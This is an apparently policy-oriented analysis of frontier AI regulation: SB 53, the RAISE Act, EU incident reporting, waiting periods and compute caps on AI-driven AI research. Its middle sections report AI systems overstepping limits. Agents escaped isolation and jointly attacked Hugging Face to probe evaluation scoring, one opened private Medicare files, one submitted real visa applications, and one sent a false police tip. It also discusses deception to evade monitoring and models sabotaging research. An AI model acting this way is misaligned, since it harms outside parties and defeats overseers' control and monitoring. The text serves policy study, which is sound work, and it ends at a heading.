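The company is now over the limit. Almost all of the risk comes from doubt about the argument, so better monitoring would barely change the total. Nobody can measure the 5% chance that the argument is wrong, so assessors have to estimate it using their own judgement.

Assessors will also disagree. If four of them estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% and 10%, the ordinary average is 3.1% and the median is 1.2%, both above the legal limit. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for combining probabilities, is 0.95%, which is below it. A law with a risk threshold would have to specify how to combine the estimates, since the company's right to operate could depend on the method.

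Writing a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years. They looked for documents to support that belief and missed the fire hazard they should have found. An AI company that has had no disaster so far could make the same mistake, based on a much shorter record.

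Lifland and colleagues accept that risk assessment is subjective, and say this makes their preferred regime less robust to a malicious or incompetent government than simpler limits. An official could try to block or help a company by choosing pessimistic or optimistic assessors. A statute could make this harder by fixing how the government picks assessors and combines their estimates, and by requiring the assessors to publish their reasons. Courts could check whether officials had followed that procedure much more easily than whether the risk was below 1%.

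## Safety plans and incident reports

Regulators have little evidence for setting a maximum level of risk or capability. California has responded by making developers produce evidence first. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, and it requires all frontier developers to report certain serious failures to the state. The law does not limit how capable or risky a model may be.

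### The case for collecting evidence first

Bommasani and colleagues called this approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold most of the technical knowledge, and public bodies check what the companies claim. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" behind the approach. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, and legislators who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring disclosure reduces the disadvantage of waiting, because the state learns something in the meantime.

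The compute threshold gives this argument some support. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave post-training out of the count, and a year later Heim recommended including it. A legislature that had written the 2024 advice into a statute would already need to amend it. If the law had instead required developers to publish how much compute they used at each stage, legislators could have seen post-training's share of the total grow.

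Bommasani and colleagues add that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious failure, so the state needs reports on what happens after release. Agencies may already have the power to deal with some of the reported problems. Where they don't, legislators can use the reports to see which powers are missing.

The main objection is that this process may be too slow. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks that AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of developing their successors as soon as summer 2027, and that rules to slow this must be in place within nine months. SB 53 requires the state to summarise the incidents it has reviewed once a year from January 2027. If Wiblin is right, legislators would see only one summary before they had to decide on such rules.

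Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and don't claim that disclosure is enough. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it learns of serious incidents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and helped write the Carnegie one, has since joined Anthropic, which must comply with SB 53.

### Publishing a plan and keeping to it

Anyone with a web browser can check whether a company has published the safety documents that SB 53 requires, and one official could confirm in an afternoon that they all exist. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares emergency rules in several places, a developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses dangerous capabilities and what precautions it will take when a model passes its thresholds. It must also publish a transparency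 report when it releases a new frontier model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that this report can be part of a system card, the document in which many developers describe a model's tests and safeguards.

Checking whether the company does what its plan promises is much harder. Suppose a framework promises that a safety committee will review any model able to carry out a serious cyberattack before staff start using it. An inspector would need the test results, the date on which staff got access, and the committee's minutes. If the tests were too easy to reveal the ability, no review would take place and the company's records would still look in order. Someone would also have to judge whether the tests were adequate, which may require an outside audit.

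SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million. But this gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one company promises to run four named tests at least 14 days before release, and a rival promises "appropriate testing". If both run the same tests and finish 12 days before release, the first has broken the law and the second almost certainly has not. Companies will notice this when they next revise their plans, which they may do at any time as long as they publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

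The $1 million penalty is also small. It is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion.

Supporters can reply that publication, unlike a fine, lets journalists and rivals compare plans and customers ask about gaps. SB 53 also forbids a large developer from making materially false statements about whether it follows its framework, and its whistleblower protections give the state a way to hear from people with inside knowledge. These pressures work best on a company that has made a specific promise, so a minimum standard for the plans would help. In November 2026 California's government proposed that the state set baseline standards itself, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

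### What each law requires

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and copies much of SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, describes the two laws' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The laws differ mainly in their reporting deadlines and the size of their penalties.

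According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, SB 315. Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2025 that Illinois legislators were considering annual outside audits as well as published plans. SB 53 does not require audits.

In the EU, the regulator gets more information than in California and the public gets less. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Providers of models with systemic risk who sign its safety chapter give the AI Office their framework and a report on each model. They publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to deal with systemic risks.

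| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act with its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Published in full, apart from permitted redactions | The same | Given to the AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary |
| What the developer must report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | "Serious incidents", mostly harm that has already happened |
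| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | No separate deadline |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

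The EU's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Under Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days for anything else. The Code applies similar deadlines to the most powerful general-purpose models and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a 2026 amendment lets some providers report directly to the AI Office instead of through member states, without changing the deadlines.

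### Taking an incident definition apart

An incident rule has to specify an event, how much harm it must cause, when the deadline starts to run, who receives the report and who may read it. SB 53's definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, cover four kinds of event:

- **Stolen weights.** Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, as the statute calls its parameters, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
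- **Catastrophe.** Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

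SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the causes that count include unsupervised cyberattacks. So except under the deception clause, which applies earlier, a developer usually has nothing to report until somebody has been hurt or the damage is very large.

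If thieves copy the weights of a model that can give expert help with a nerve agent, SB 53 does not require the company to tell the Office of Emergency Services until somebody is hurt. The 24-hour rule does not change this, because it applies only to a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk, and the theft does not count as one until it causes an injury. The EU's Code, by contrast, treats the copying of weights as a reportable breach in itself.

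This narrow definition fits badly with the legislature's stated aims. The findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), describe timely reports as a way to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks" and let them respond if dangerous capabilities appear. If a report comes only after an injury, authorities learn about such a capability late. The definition does have advantages, since courts know what a bodily injury is and companies can tell quite easily whether one has occurred.

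The same law's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, which also covers unauthorised access to weights that causes "damage to, or loss of, property" (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*). This wording helps to determine which employees the law protects, but it does not extend what the company must report.

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, according to the text of the reporting section at Counsel Stack. A California State Assembly committee analysis had described it as running from the incident itself, a deadline a company could miss before it knew that anything had happened. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. The reasonable-belief standard makes it harder for a company to postpone the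 deadline by refusing to reach a conclusion.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The public gets only a yearly summary, which must be anonymised and aggregated. If only five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, as Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate, anonymity will be hard to achieve. A summary that mentioned a breach at a company with a popular chatbot would narrow the possibilities to two or three firms, so officials may have to leave out most of the detail that other developers could learn from.

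### Two incidents of 2026 under SB 53

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that other developers then found similar incidents of their own, which they had not previously discovered or disclosed.

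The other incident began a month earlier, in June, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September.

Assuming that the models involved count as frontier models, SB 53 applies to the two incidents as follows.

| Clause of SB 53 | Attack on Hugging Face | Medicare files |
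|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Does not apply, because nobody was injured | Does not apply, because the agent opened files, not weights, and nobody was injured |
| Catastrophe | Fits "cyberattack", but not the requirement of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Does not apply, for the same reason of scale |
| Loss of control | Control was lost, but nobody was injured | Control was arguably lost, but nobody was injured |
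| Deception | Arguable | Applies only if the agent deceived OpenAI and the risk test is met |

The deception clause is the only one that might have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. The agents got around the isolation meant to keep them apart, which was one of OpenAI's controls. But OpenAI could argue that finding a gap in a barrier is not a deceptive technique. That argument would be much weaker if the agents disguised their messages or hid the board from the staff watching them.

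The exclusion for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this evaluation was designed to elicit hacking. OpenAI might reply that a hacking evaluation invites agents to get around any obstacle. The state would also have to show that the agents' conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents jointly attacking an outside company seems like good evidence of that, though a court could decide that breaking into a model-sharing site falls too far short of killing 50 people to demonstrate such a risk.

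If the clause did apply, the reporting deadline would depend on the date of discovery. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The deadline would therefore have been 4 August in California and 23 July in New York, had New York's law been in force. Officials would already have known about the attack from Hugging Face, but they would have learned from a prompt OpenAI report who was probably responsible.

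The Medicare incident falls outside SB 53 more clearly. Opening private files does not physically injure anyone, and an agent can do it without deceiving its developer. Had a 15-day deadline applied, OpenAI would have missed it if it had learned of the incident before 26 August. The EU's definition fits this kind of harm better because it includes infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights. A similar incident involving European patients' records might well count, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

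Federal guidance published in October 2026 covers this gap, but it is voluntary. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, three US agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An event can qualify without affecting anyone outside the company. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one, and it sets up channels for sharing information about both with the government.

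The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly count as a control incident. The Medicare incident would count if the agent overstepped a limit to reach the files. Hoefer thinks another case from 2026 looks like a control incident too. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August.

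### California's proposed changes

On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom published recommendations for changing California's AI laws. CalMatters reports that the proposals would expand incident reporting and shorten the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would have to disclose any loss of control, even if no one was hurt, according to Wiblin. The legislature could take up the proposals from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. Unless legislators use a faster procedure, a bill they pass in 2027 would take effect in January 2028.

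Without the requirement of injury, the Hugging Face attack would clearly have been reportable, with a deadline of 22 July. Whether the incidents involving the Medicare files and the visa applications were reportable would depend on the meaning of "loss of control", which SB 53 does not define. If the term covered everything a developer did not intend, it would include a chatbot giving a wrong answer as well as an agent opening the wrong file. Legislators could adapt the federal definition, which requires a "significant" action that compromises a control. That definition also excludes incidents caused primarily by an attacker's instructions, though a state might want those reported too.

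A shorter deadline would not have brought the Medicare incident to light before August, because OpenAI did not know about it. Similarly, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard in early October. Most of that delay came before a deadline based on discovery would have started.

Legislators could address late discovery by borrowing from American health privacy rules, which treat an organisation as having discovered a breach on the day it would have known of it "by exercising reasonable diligence". A developer could then not postpone the deadline indefinitely by never looking at its agents' logs. Courts would have to decide how often a diligent company checks them. Automatic monitoring may not be enough. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than monitoring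 software reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Whether officials would receive too many reports

A law that requires reports even when no one was hurt can produce a large number of them, as with medical devices. American manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), normally within 30 days, about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The FDA now receives more than two million reports a year.

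Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the industries the FDA regulates. If ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year, roughly the number of losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI, the state would receive 800 reports, or 0.04% of the FDA's total. At two working days per report, about seven officials could handle the resulting 1,600 days of work each year.

A loose definition would produce far more reports than seven officials could review. Suppose each of the ten developers runs a million agent tasks a day, and in one task out of 10,000 the agent does something minor that nobody told it to do, such as opening a file outside its assigned folder. Each developer would have 100 such events a day, and together they would have 365,000 a year. Reviewing them at the same pace would take more than 3,300 officials. Seven officials could check only about one report in 475, so they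 could easily miss an event like the Hugging Face attack.

The 48-hour deadline could cause a different kind of over-reporting, depending on when it starts. Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 agent sessions a month and 20 of them involve a loss of control. Its software flags 19 of those 20, along with 1% of the harmless sessions, or about 1,000. Each alert takes a week to investigate.

| Deadline starts when | Reports under a 15-day deadline | Reports under a 48-hour deadline |
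|---|---|---|
| The software raises an alert | About 19 | About 1,019 |
| Staff confirm the incident | About 19 | About 19 |

If the deadline starts when the software raises an alert, one company would file about 1,000 false reports a month under the shorter period. If it starts when staff confirm the incident, the company reports only real incidents but can delay the deadline by investigating slowly. New York's "reasonably believing" standard falls between these. An alert that is right about 2% of the time hardly justifies a reasonable belief, but a company that found an agent's messages on an unauthorised board would have one well before it finished investigating.

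Companies may also struggle to write a useful report in two days. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report when it learns more, so the state could accept a few lines at first. The EU's Code similarly provides for a short initial report and fuller ones later. A deadline of two or three days is not unusual, since GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has long required companies to report most personal data breaches within 72 hours.

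Letting developers report minor incidents as quarterly totals would reduce the volume of reports, but it could also hide how often those incidents happen. The FDA accepted similar summary reports for some medical devices and left them out of its public database. Kaiser Health News found in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* (2019) that companies had publicly submitted 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions from surgical staplers in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone into a hidden database. Surgeons who checked the public figures would have thought the staplers far safer than they were. The FDA ended the programme in 2019. Quarterly totals for AI incidents would probably do less damage if the state published them.

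The FDA's test for malfunctions may be more useful than its summaries. A similar test could require AI developers to report any loss of control that would be likely to cause serious harm if it recurred. The test would have to consider recurrence in other places where the AI could plausibly do the same thing. If OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face again, probably nobody would be injured, but people might be if the agents broke into a hospital's network in the same way.

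### Why a company might stay silent

Developers may not report candidly even if the law defines incidents well. Hoefer points out that a report detailed enough to prevent the next incident would say what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is also valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but its reporting section gives developers no immunity. The attorney general, who enforces the law and is already suing OpenAI, may also handle the reports.

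Suppose a company has an incident that only arguably falls under the deception clause. If it stays silent, there may be a 20% chance that the state finds out and fines it the maximum of $1 million, an expected cost of $200,000. If a candid report would add $5 million to its expected legal costs, silence is much cheaper. A shorter reporting deadline would not change this. At the same chance of detection, the fine would need to exceed $25 million before reporting became cheaper.

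Aviation separates learning from punishment. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes how Annex 13, the international rules on air accident investigation, requires no-blame investigations of near misses. In the United States, pilots, controllers and others can also report safety problems voluntarily through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The reports go to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. The aviation regulator will usually not fine people or suspend their licences for unintentional violations they report within ten days. The scheme receives around 100,000 reports a year.

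The aviation scheme would be harder to copy for frontier AI, because hiding one developer among ten would be much more difficult than NASA's task of hiding one pilot among hundreds of thousands. People harmed by an AI company may also reasonably object to a rule that lets it avoid a penalty by confessing. The aviation scheme does not protect people who report accidents or crimes, and a version for AI could have similar limits. The state could promise not to use a prompt and honest report as evidence against the company that wrote it, but still be free to prove the same facts from logs, emails and witnesses.

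## Limits on using AI to improve AI

Disclosure laws such as SB 53 help only if legislators have time to act on what they learn, and capability thresholds help only if developers finish their safeguards before their models reach them. AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments. If this makes each new model arrive sooner, legislators and developers have less time, even if every company follows the rules. Some researchers and officials, and Anthropic's chief executive, therefore want the law to limit the pace of AI development itself.

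### Why pace matters

Suppose a model with a dangerous skill is 12 months away at the present rate of progress, and the world needs nine months to prepare for it. If AI doubles the rate of progress, the model arrives in six months, three months too early. At ten times the present rate, it arrives in about five weeks. AI might speed up the preparations too, but some of them depend on people outside the AI companies, such as the staff who update a hospital's computers.

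Nobody knows how much AI could speed up AI development. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, that suggests a factor of two to 20. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit, reasons that fewer than a hundred people may drive the biggest advances today, and that a company whose AI matched those people could run thousands or millions of copies. Progress would then be fastest just as the most extreme risks appeared, which is when Davidson thinks caution matters most.

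Copies of an AI researcher would still need chips for their experiments. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the need for chips as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with diminishing returns to new ideas and having to retrain models from scratch. It treats none of them as decisive.

### Partial automation and full self-improvement

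Under partial automation, AI does some of the tasks in AI research and people do the rest, including deciding what to try next. In full recursive self-improvement, a model designs and builds its successor without human involvement, and the successor can do the same. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says no model can do this yet but one may in the near future.

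Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models and now works at OpenAI, draws much the same line in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay that gives his personal views. He says the ordinary kind, which he calls "weak recursion", is common in the history of technology. Smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new track. As far as he knows, "strong recursion", in which a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor, has never happened. He supports laws to keep people in real control of AI development but opposes banning the use of AI to build better AI.

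The trouble with writing this distinction into law is that partial automation can come very close to full automation. If AI does a share *a* of the work and does it *s* times faster than people would, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of the whole project, if AI is ten times faster at its share |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
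| 80% | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

The formula assumes that tasks are done one after another and that people work no faster than before. It shows why the tasks still done by people limit the speed of the whole project, and why the acceleration grows steeply as those tasks disappear. It is hard to predict which tasks AI will take over last. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that AI may take a while to learn to negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers, but notes that designing algorithms also seemed fairly safe from automation until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind model, began doing it.

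A ban on full recursive self-improvement would attract wide support, but a company could automate 95% of its research and work almost seven times as fast without violating it. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026), which carries Governor Newsom's announcement, defines the term as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". If a statute used only those words, a company could try to avoid it by having one employee approve each step.

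### How much of the work AI does now

A law that took effect at some level of automation would need a way to measure that level. Companies have published several figures about their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems in May.

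Lines of code are easy to count but are a weak proxy for research, because ten thousand lines of routine tests may matter less than one line that changes how a model learns. Anthropic has since tried to measure the research itself, using its own models to make the ratings. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising.

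Suppose Claude clearly led 26 of 100 research tasks and shared the lead with a person on 30 more. An index of Claude-led tasks would be 26% if the shared tasks counted as human work and 56% if they counted as Claude's. A law that imposed duties at 50% would let the regulated company decide how to count the shared tasks, unless the statute defined "led" and an outsider rated a sample of the tasks.

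Outsiders have measured how fast the models improve, which is slightly different. METR, with extensive access to Anthropic's staff and data, concluded in November 2026 that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Hyperdimensional, METR was confident that larger training runs did not explain the change. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' abilities. Ball adds that training is only part of a company's computing. Anthropic also runs models to write code, design experiments and produce synthetic data, and every leading company has greatly expanded that kind of use. He also suspects that people usually specified the "well-specified" tasks.

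A few days before METR's study, Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so this disclosure carries more legal weight than a blog post. But Anthropic wrote the definition and can change it.

### Making new models wait

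Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. This would give people time to study the model before it helped to build the next. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants a qualified agency to be able to extend the period, and that he compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

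Anthropic has set itself a shorter period of 14 days, which it may lengthen later. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model for research on future models, except for safety work.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer delay. Their best guess was that companies should use an AI model in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They expect this rule to slow progress less than a limit on computing power would while models are weak, and more when models are strong. The delay would also postpone the point when a model is capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to serve the model's own aims. Companies would probably sell a model to the public before using it in their own research, which would give everyone else some time to adapt to it.

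In each case, the auditor counts the days between the end of training and the model's first use in research. We can calculate how tight each limit is by assuming that a model can build its successor instantly once its wait is over. The waiting period then sets the maximum number of times a year that one model can help build the next.

| Waiting period | Most successive generations in a year |
|---|---|
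| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |
| Nine months | 1 |

Building a model currently takes long enough that a short wait has little effect. If each generation takes 120 days, 14 more days make the cycle 12% longer, while 90 more days make it 75% longer. The actual slowdown would be smaller, since researchers can keep working with the older model during the wait. None of the periods limits how much better each generation is than the last. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety non-profit CivAI, called Amodei's waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

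The parties may disagree about when the count of days begins. A developer could declare that training had ended, spend the next 60 days on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then immediately start using a much better model. If the law restarted the count after any further training, a model that its developer adjusted every week would never become available. A workable rule would have to restart the count only after a substantial change, and legislators would have to define "substantial", perhaps as a share of the original training compute, as the EU does for people who modify someone else's model.

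A company could also use the new model indirectly, by having it write practice material for an older model that would then do the research. If the rule covered indirect use, an outside evaluator working inside the company could detect this from logs of who used the model and for what. The rule would also need to define which models "advance the frontier", by comparing them either with the company's own best model or with the best model from any company. Under the second test, a company slightly behind its rivals could use each new model immediately.

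### Reserving computing power for other work

Companies need chips to train models, run experiments and operate the AI agents that help with both. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that the largest AI companies devote at least 70% of their computing power to running models for outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research. They think it is right to start restricting progress aggressively once AI can fully automate software engineering, but they disagree about whether to start sooner. Their median forecasts for full automation fall between 2027 and 2030.

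If a company has 100 units of computing power, 70 go to customers and 25 to published safety work, leaving five for making models more capable, which includes training new ones. The company could, however, describe ten units of capability research as something else.

| | Outside customers | Published safety work | Capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company reports | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| What happens if it counts 10 units of capability work as safety | 70 | 15 | 15 |
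| What happens if it counts 10 units of capability work as customer use | 60 | 25 | 15 |

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and may use only five for capability research. It could triple that research by secretly using ten more units and labelling them as something else. A company that openly devoted 50 units to capability research would gain only a fifth by hiding ten more. A tighter limit therefore increases the relative gain from a small amount of cheating. Auditors would also have to be very accurate, because an error of one unit would equal 20% of the permitted research.

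Lifland and colleagues would have outside auditors with extensive internal access check the shares. By default, a company would publish the results and code of everything it ran on the safety share, so that auditors wouldn't have to judge whether each project was really about safety. If it hid capability research in the safety share, it would pay for all the computing while its rivals got the findings free. Auditors would mostly check whether the company had published the work, which is much easier than deciding what the work was for.

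The drawback is that companies may keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and researchers may then learn less about the models that matter. Lifland and colleagues would allow some redactions with auditors' approval, and would start with a floor of about 5% before raising it towards 25%. In their modelling, they assume that even honest safety work on the full share advances capabilities as much as another five units of capability research would, which gives the company ten effective units even if no one cheats.

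Two developers could get around the share for customers by buying access to each other's models for research and reporting each other as outside customers. To prevent this, the law would have to exclude sales to other AI developers, or at least require auditors to check how the buyer used the model.

A percentage limit also lets the absolute amount of computing grow. A company with a million modern chips could use 50,000 of them within the 5%. At the 35% utilisation assumed earlier, those chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 66 days, enough for a model to cross the threshold in SB 53. If the company doubled its chips, the permitted training run would double too. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* discusses whether chips that accumulate during a slowdown could themselves become dangerous. When the limit ended, the company in the example could move from five units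 of capability research to 50 in a day.

Lifland and colleagues accept that fixed shares would cause most of the delay too early for their purposes, while models were still fairly weak. Time would be more valuable later, when the danger was greater and the models were good enough to help with safety research.

### California's compute report and cap

Governor Newsom's November recommendations, drafted with help from four outside experts, include a weaker measure. Companies would report every quarter how they divided their computing power, including how much went to AI systems doing AI research. According to Wiblin, the state could then cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the disclosure and the limits as separate recommendations, so the legislature could adopt the reporting requirement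 without the cap.

The share depends on which computation counts as used by an AI doing research. Suppose a company with 100 units of computation uses four to run its research agents. The agents design and launch experiments that use another 20. Experiments designed by people, with code written by the agents, use 16 more. The other 60 units serve customers.

| What the law counts | Share the company reports |
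|---|---|
| Running the agents | 4% |
| Running the agents, and the experiments they design | 24% |
| All research in which the agents take part | 40% |

This company would be well below a 10% cap under the first definition, but would have to cut most of its automated research under the second. The first definition is the simplest to measure but probably the worst guide to the danger, since a few agents can direct a very large experiment. Under the second, a company could have an employee sign off on each design and then report the design as a person's work.

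Quarterly reports can also hide short bursts of automated research. A company that did none for two months and devoted 60% of its computing power to it in the third would report an average of 20%. If progress is as fast as supporters of the cap fear, one month may be enough to matter. Weekly figures would show the burst, and a company that uses software to schedule work on its chips should be able to produce them.

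The cap could disappear before the plan becomes law. When Becerra, the governor-elect, welcomed the recommendations, he mentioned standards, independent verification, incident reporting and the shutdown power, but not the cap. Wiblin considers the cap the most important part. He also expects companies to challenge the package on grounds such as free speech and the reach of state law.

If Wiblin is right about the summer of 2027, a cap taking effect in January 2028, the usual date, would come too late. An urgency measure takes effect when the governor signs it, but it needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats have that many seats, though a few defections could force them to weaken the bill. A special session needs only a simple majority, and its laws take effect about three months after it ends. If Becerra called one early in 2027 and it finished in March, a cap could be in force in June.

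### What counts as AI research

Every limit described so far, except a total ban on training, depends on someone deciding whether a piece of work improves AI. Wiblin warns that California's law will need a definition that companies cannot evade by relabeling their work. Some kinds of work are easy to classify, but others are harder because they have two purposes.

| Work that a model does | Narrow definition: designing or training the next model | Wide definition: anything likely to make AI more capable or cheaper |
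|---|---|---|
| Invents a better training method | Covered | Covered |
| Rewrites the software that answers customers so that it uses half as many chips | Not covered | Covered, because the spare chips can run experiments |
| Finds out why models ignore instructions, and fixes it | Arguable | Covered, because an obedient model is also more useful |
| Writes the company's payroll system | Not covered | Probably not covered |

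The narrow definition covers too little, and a well-advised company would describe most of its research in terms that fall outside it. The wide definition could cover much of the ordinary work of a software company, which would then have to ask an auditor before using its own product.

Anthropic's safety exemption faces the same difficulty. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Such a project would presumably be exempt from the 14-day wait. But researchers also make models more capable by proposing and testing hypotheses, and the findings may carry over. Removing the exemption would solve the labelling problem, but it would also delay the safety work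 that the waiting period is meant to allow time for.

Lifland and colleagues prefer exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies exploited them. One of their alternatives is to allow AI in safety research only on the share of computing power whose results the company publishes. Another is for auditors to estimate how much a company would gain by building its safety findings into its best models, and to adjust the required share accordingly. The second rule would depend on the research's effects rather than its purpose, which a company can describe however it likes. But an auditor can only estimate the effects, and the company knows far more about them.

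The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a narrower approach, in which policymakers would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to shift resources to wider use of existing AI or to making automated research safer. A list of activities is clearer than the phrase "AI research" and would exclude ordinary programming. But it could go out of date within months, so an agency would probably have to maintain it.

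### Limiting growth directly

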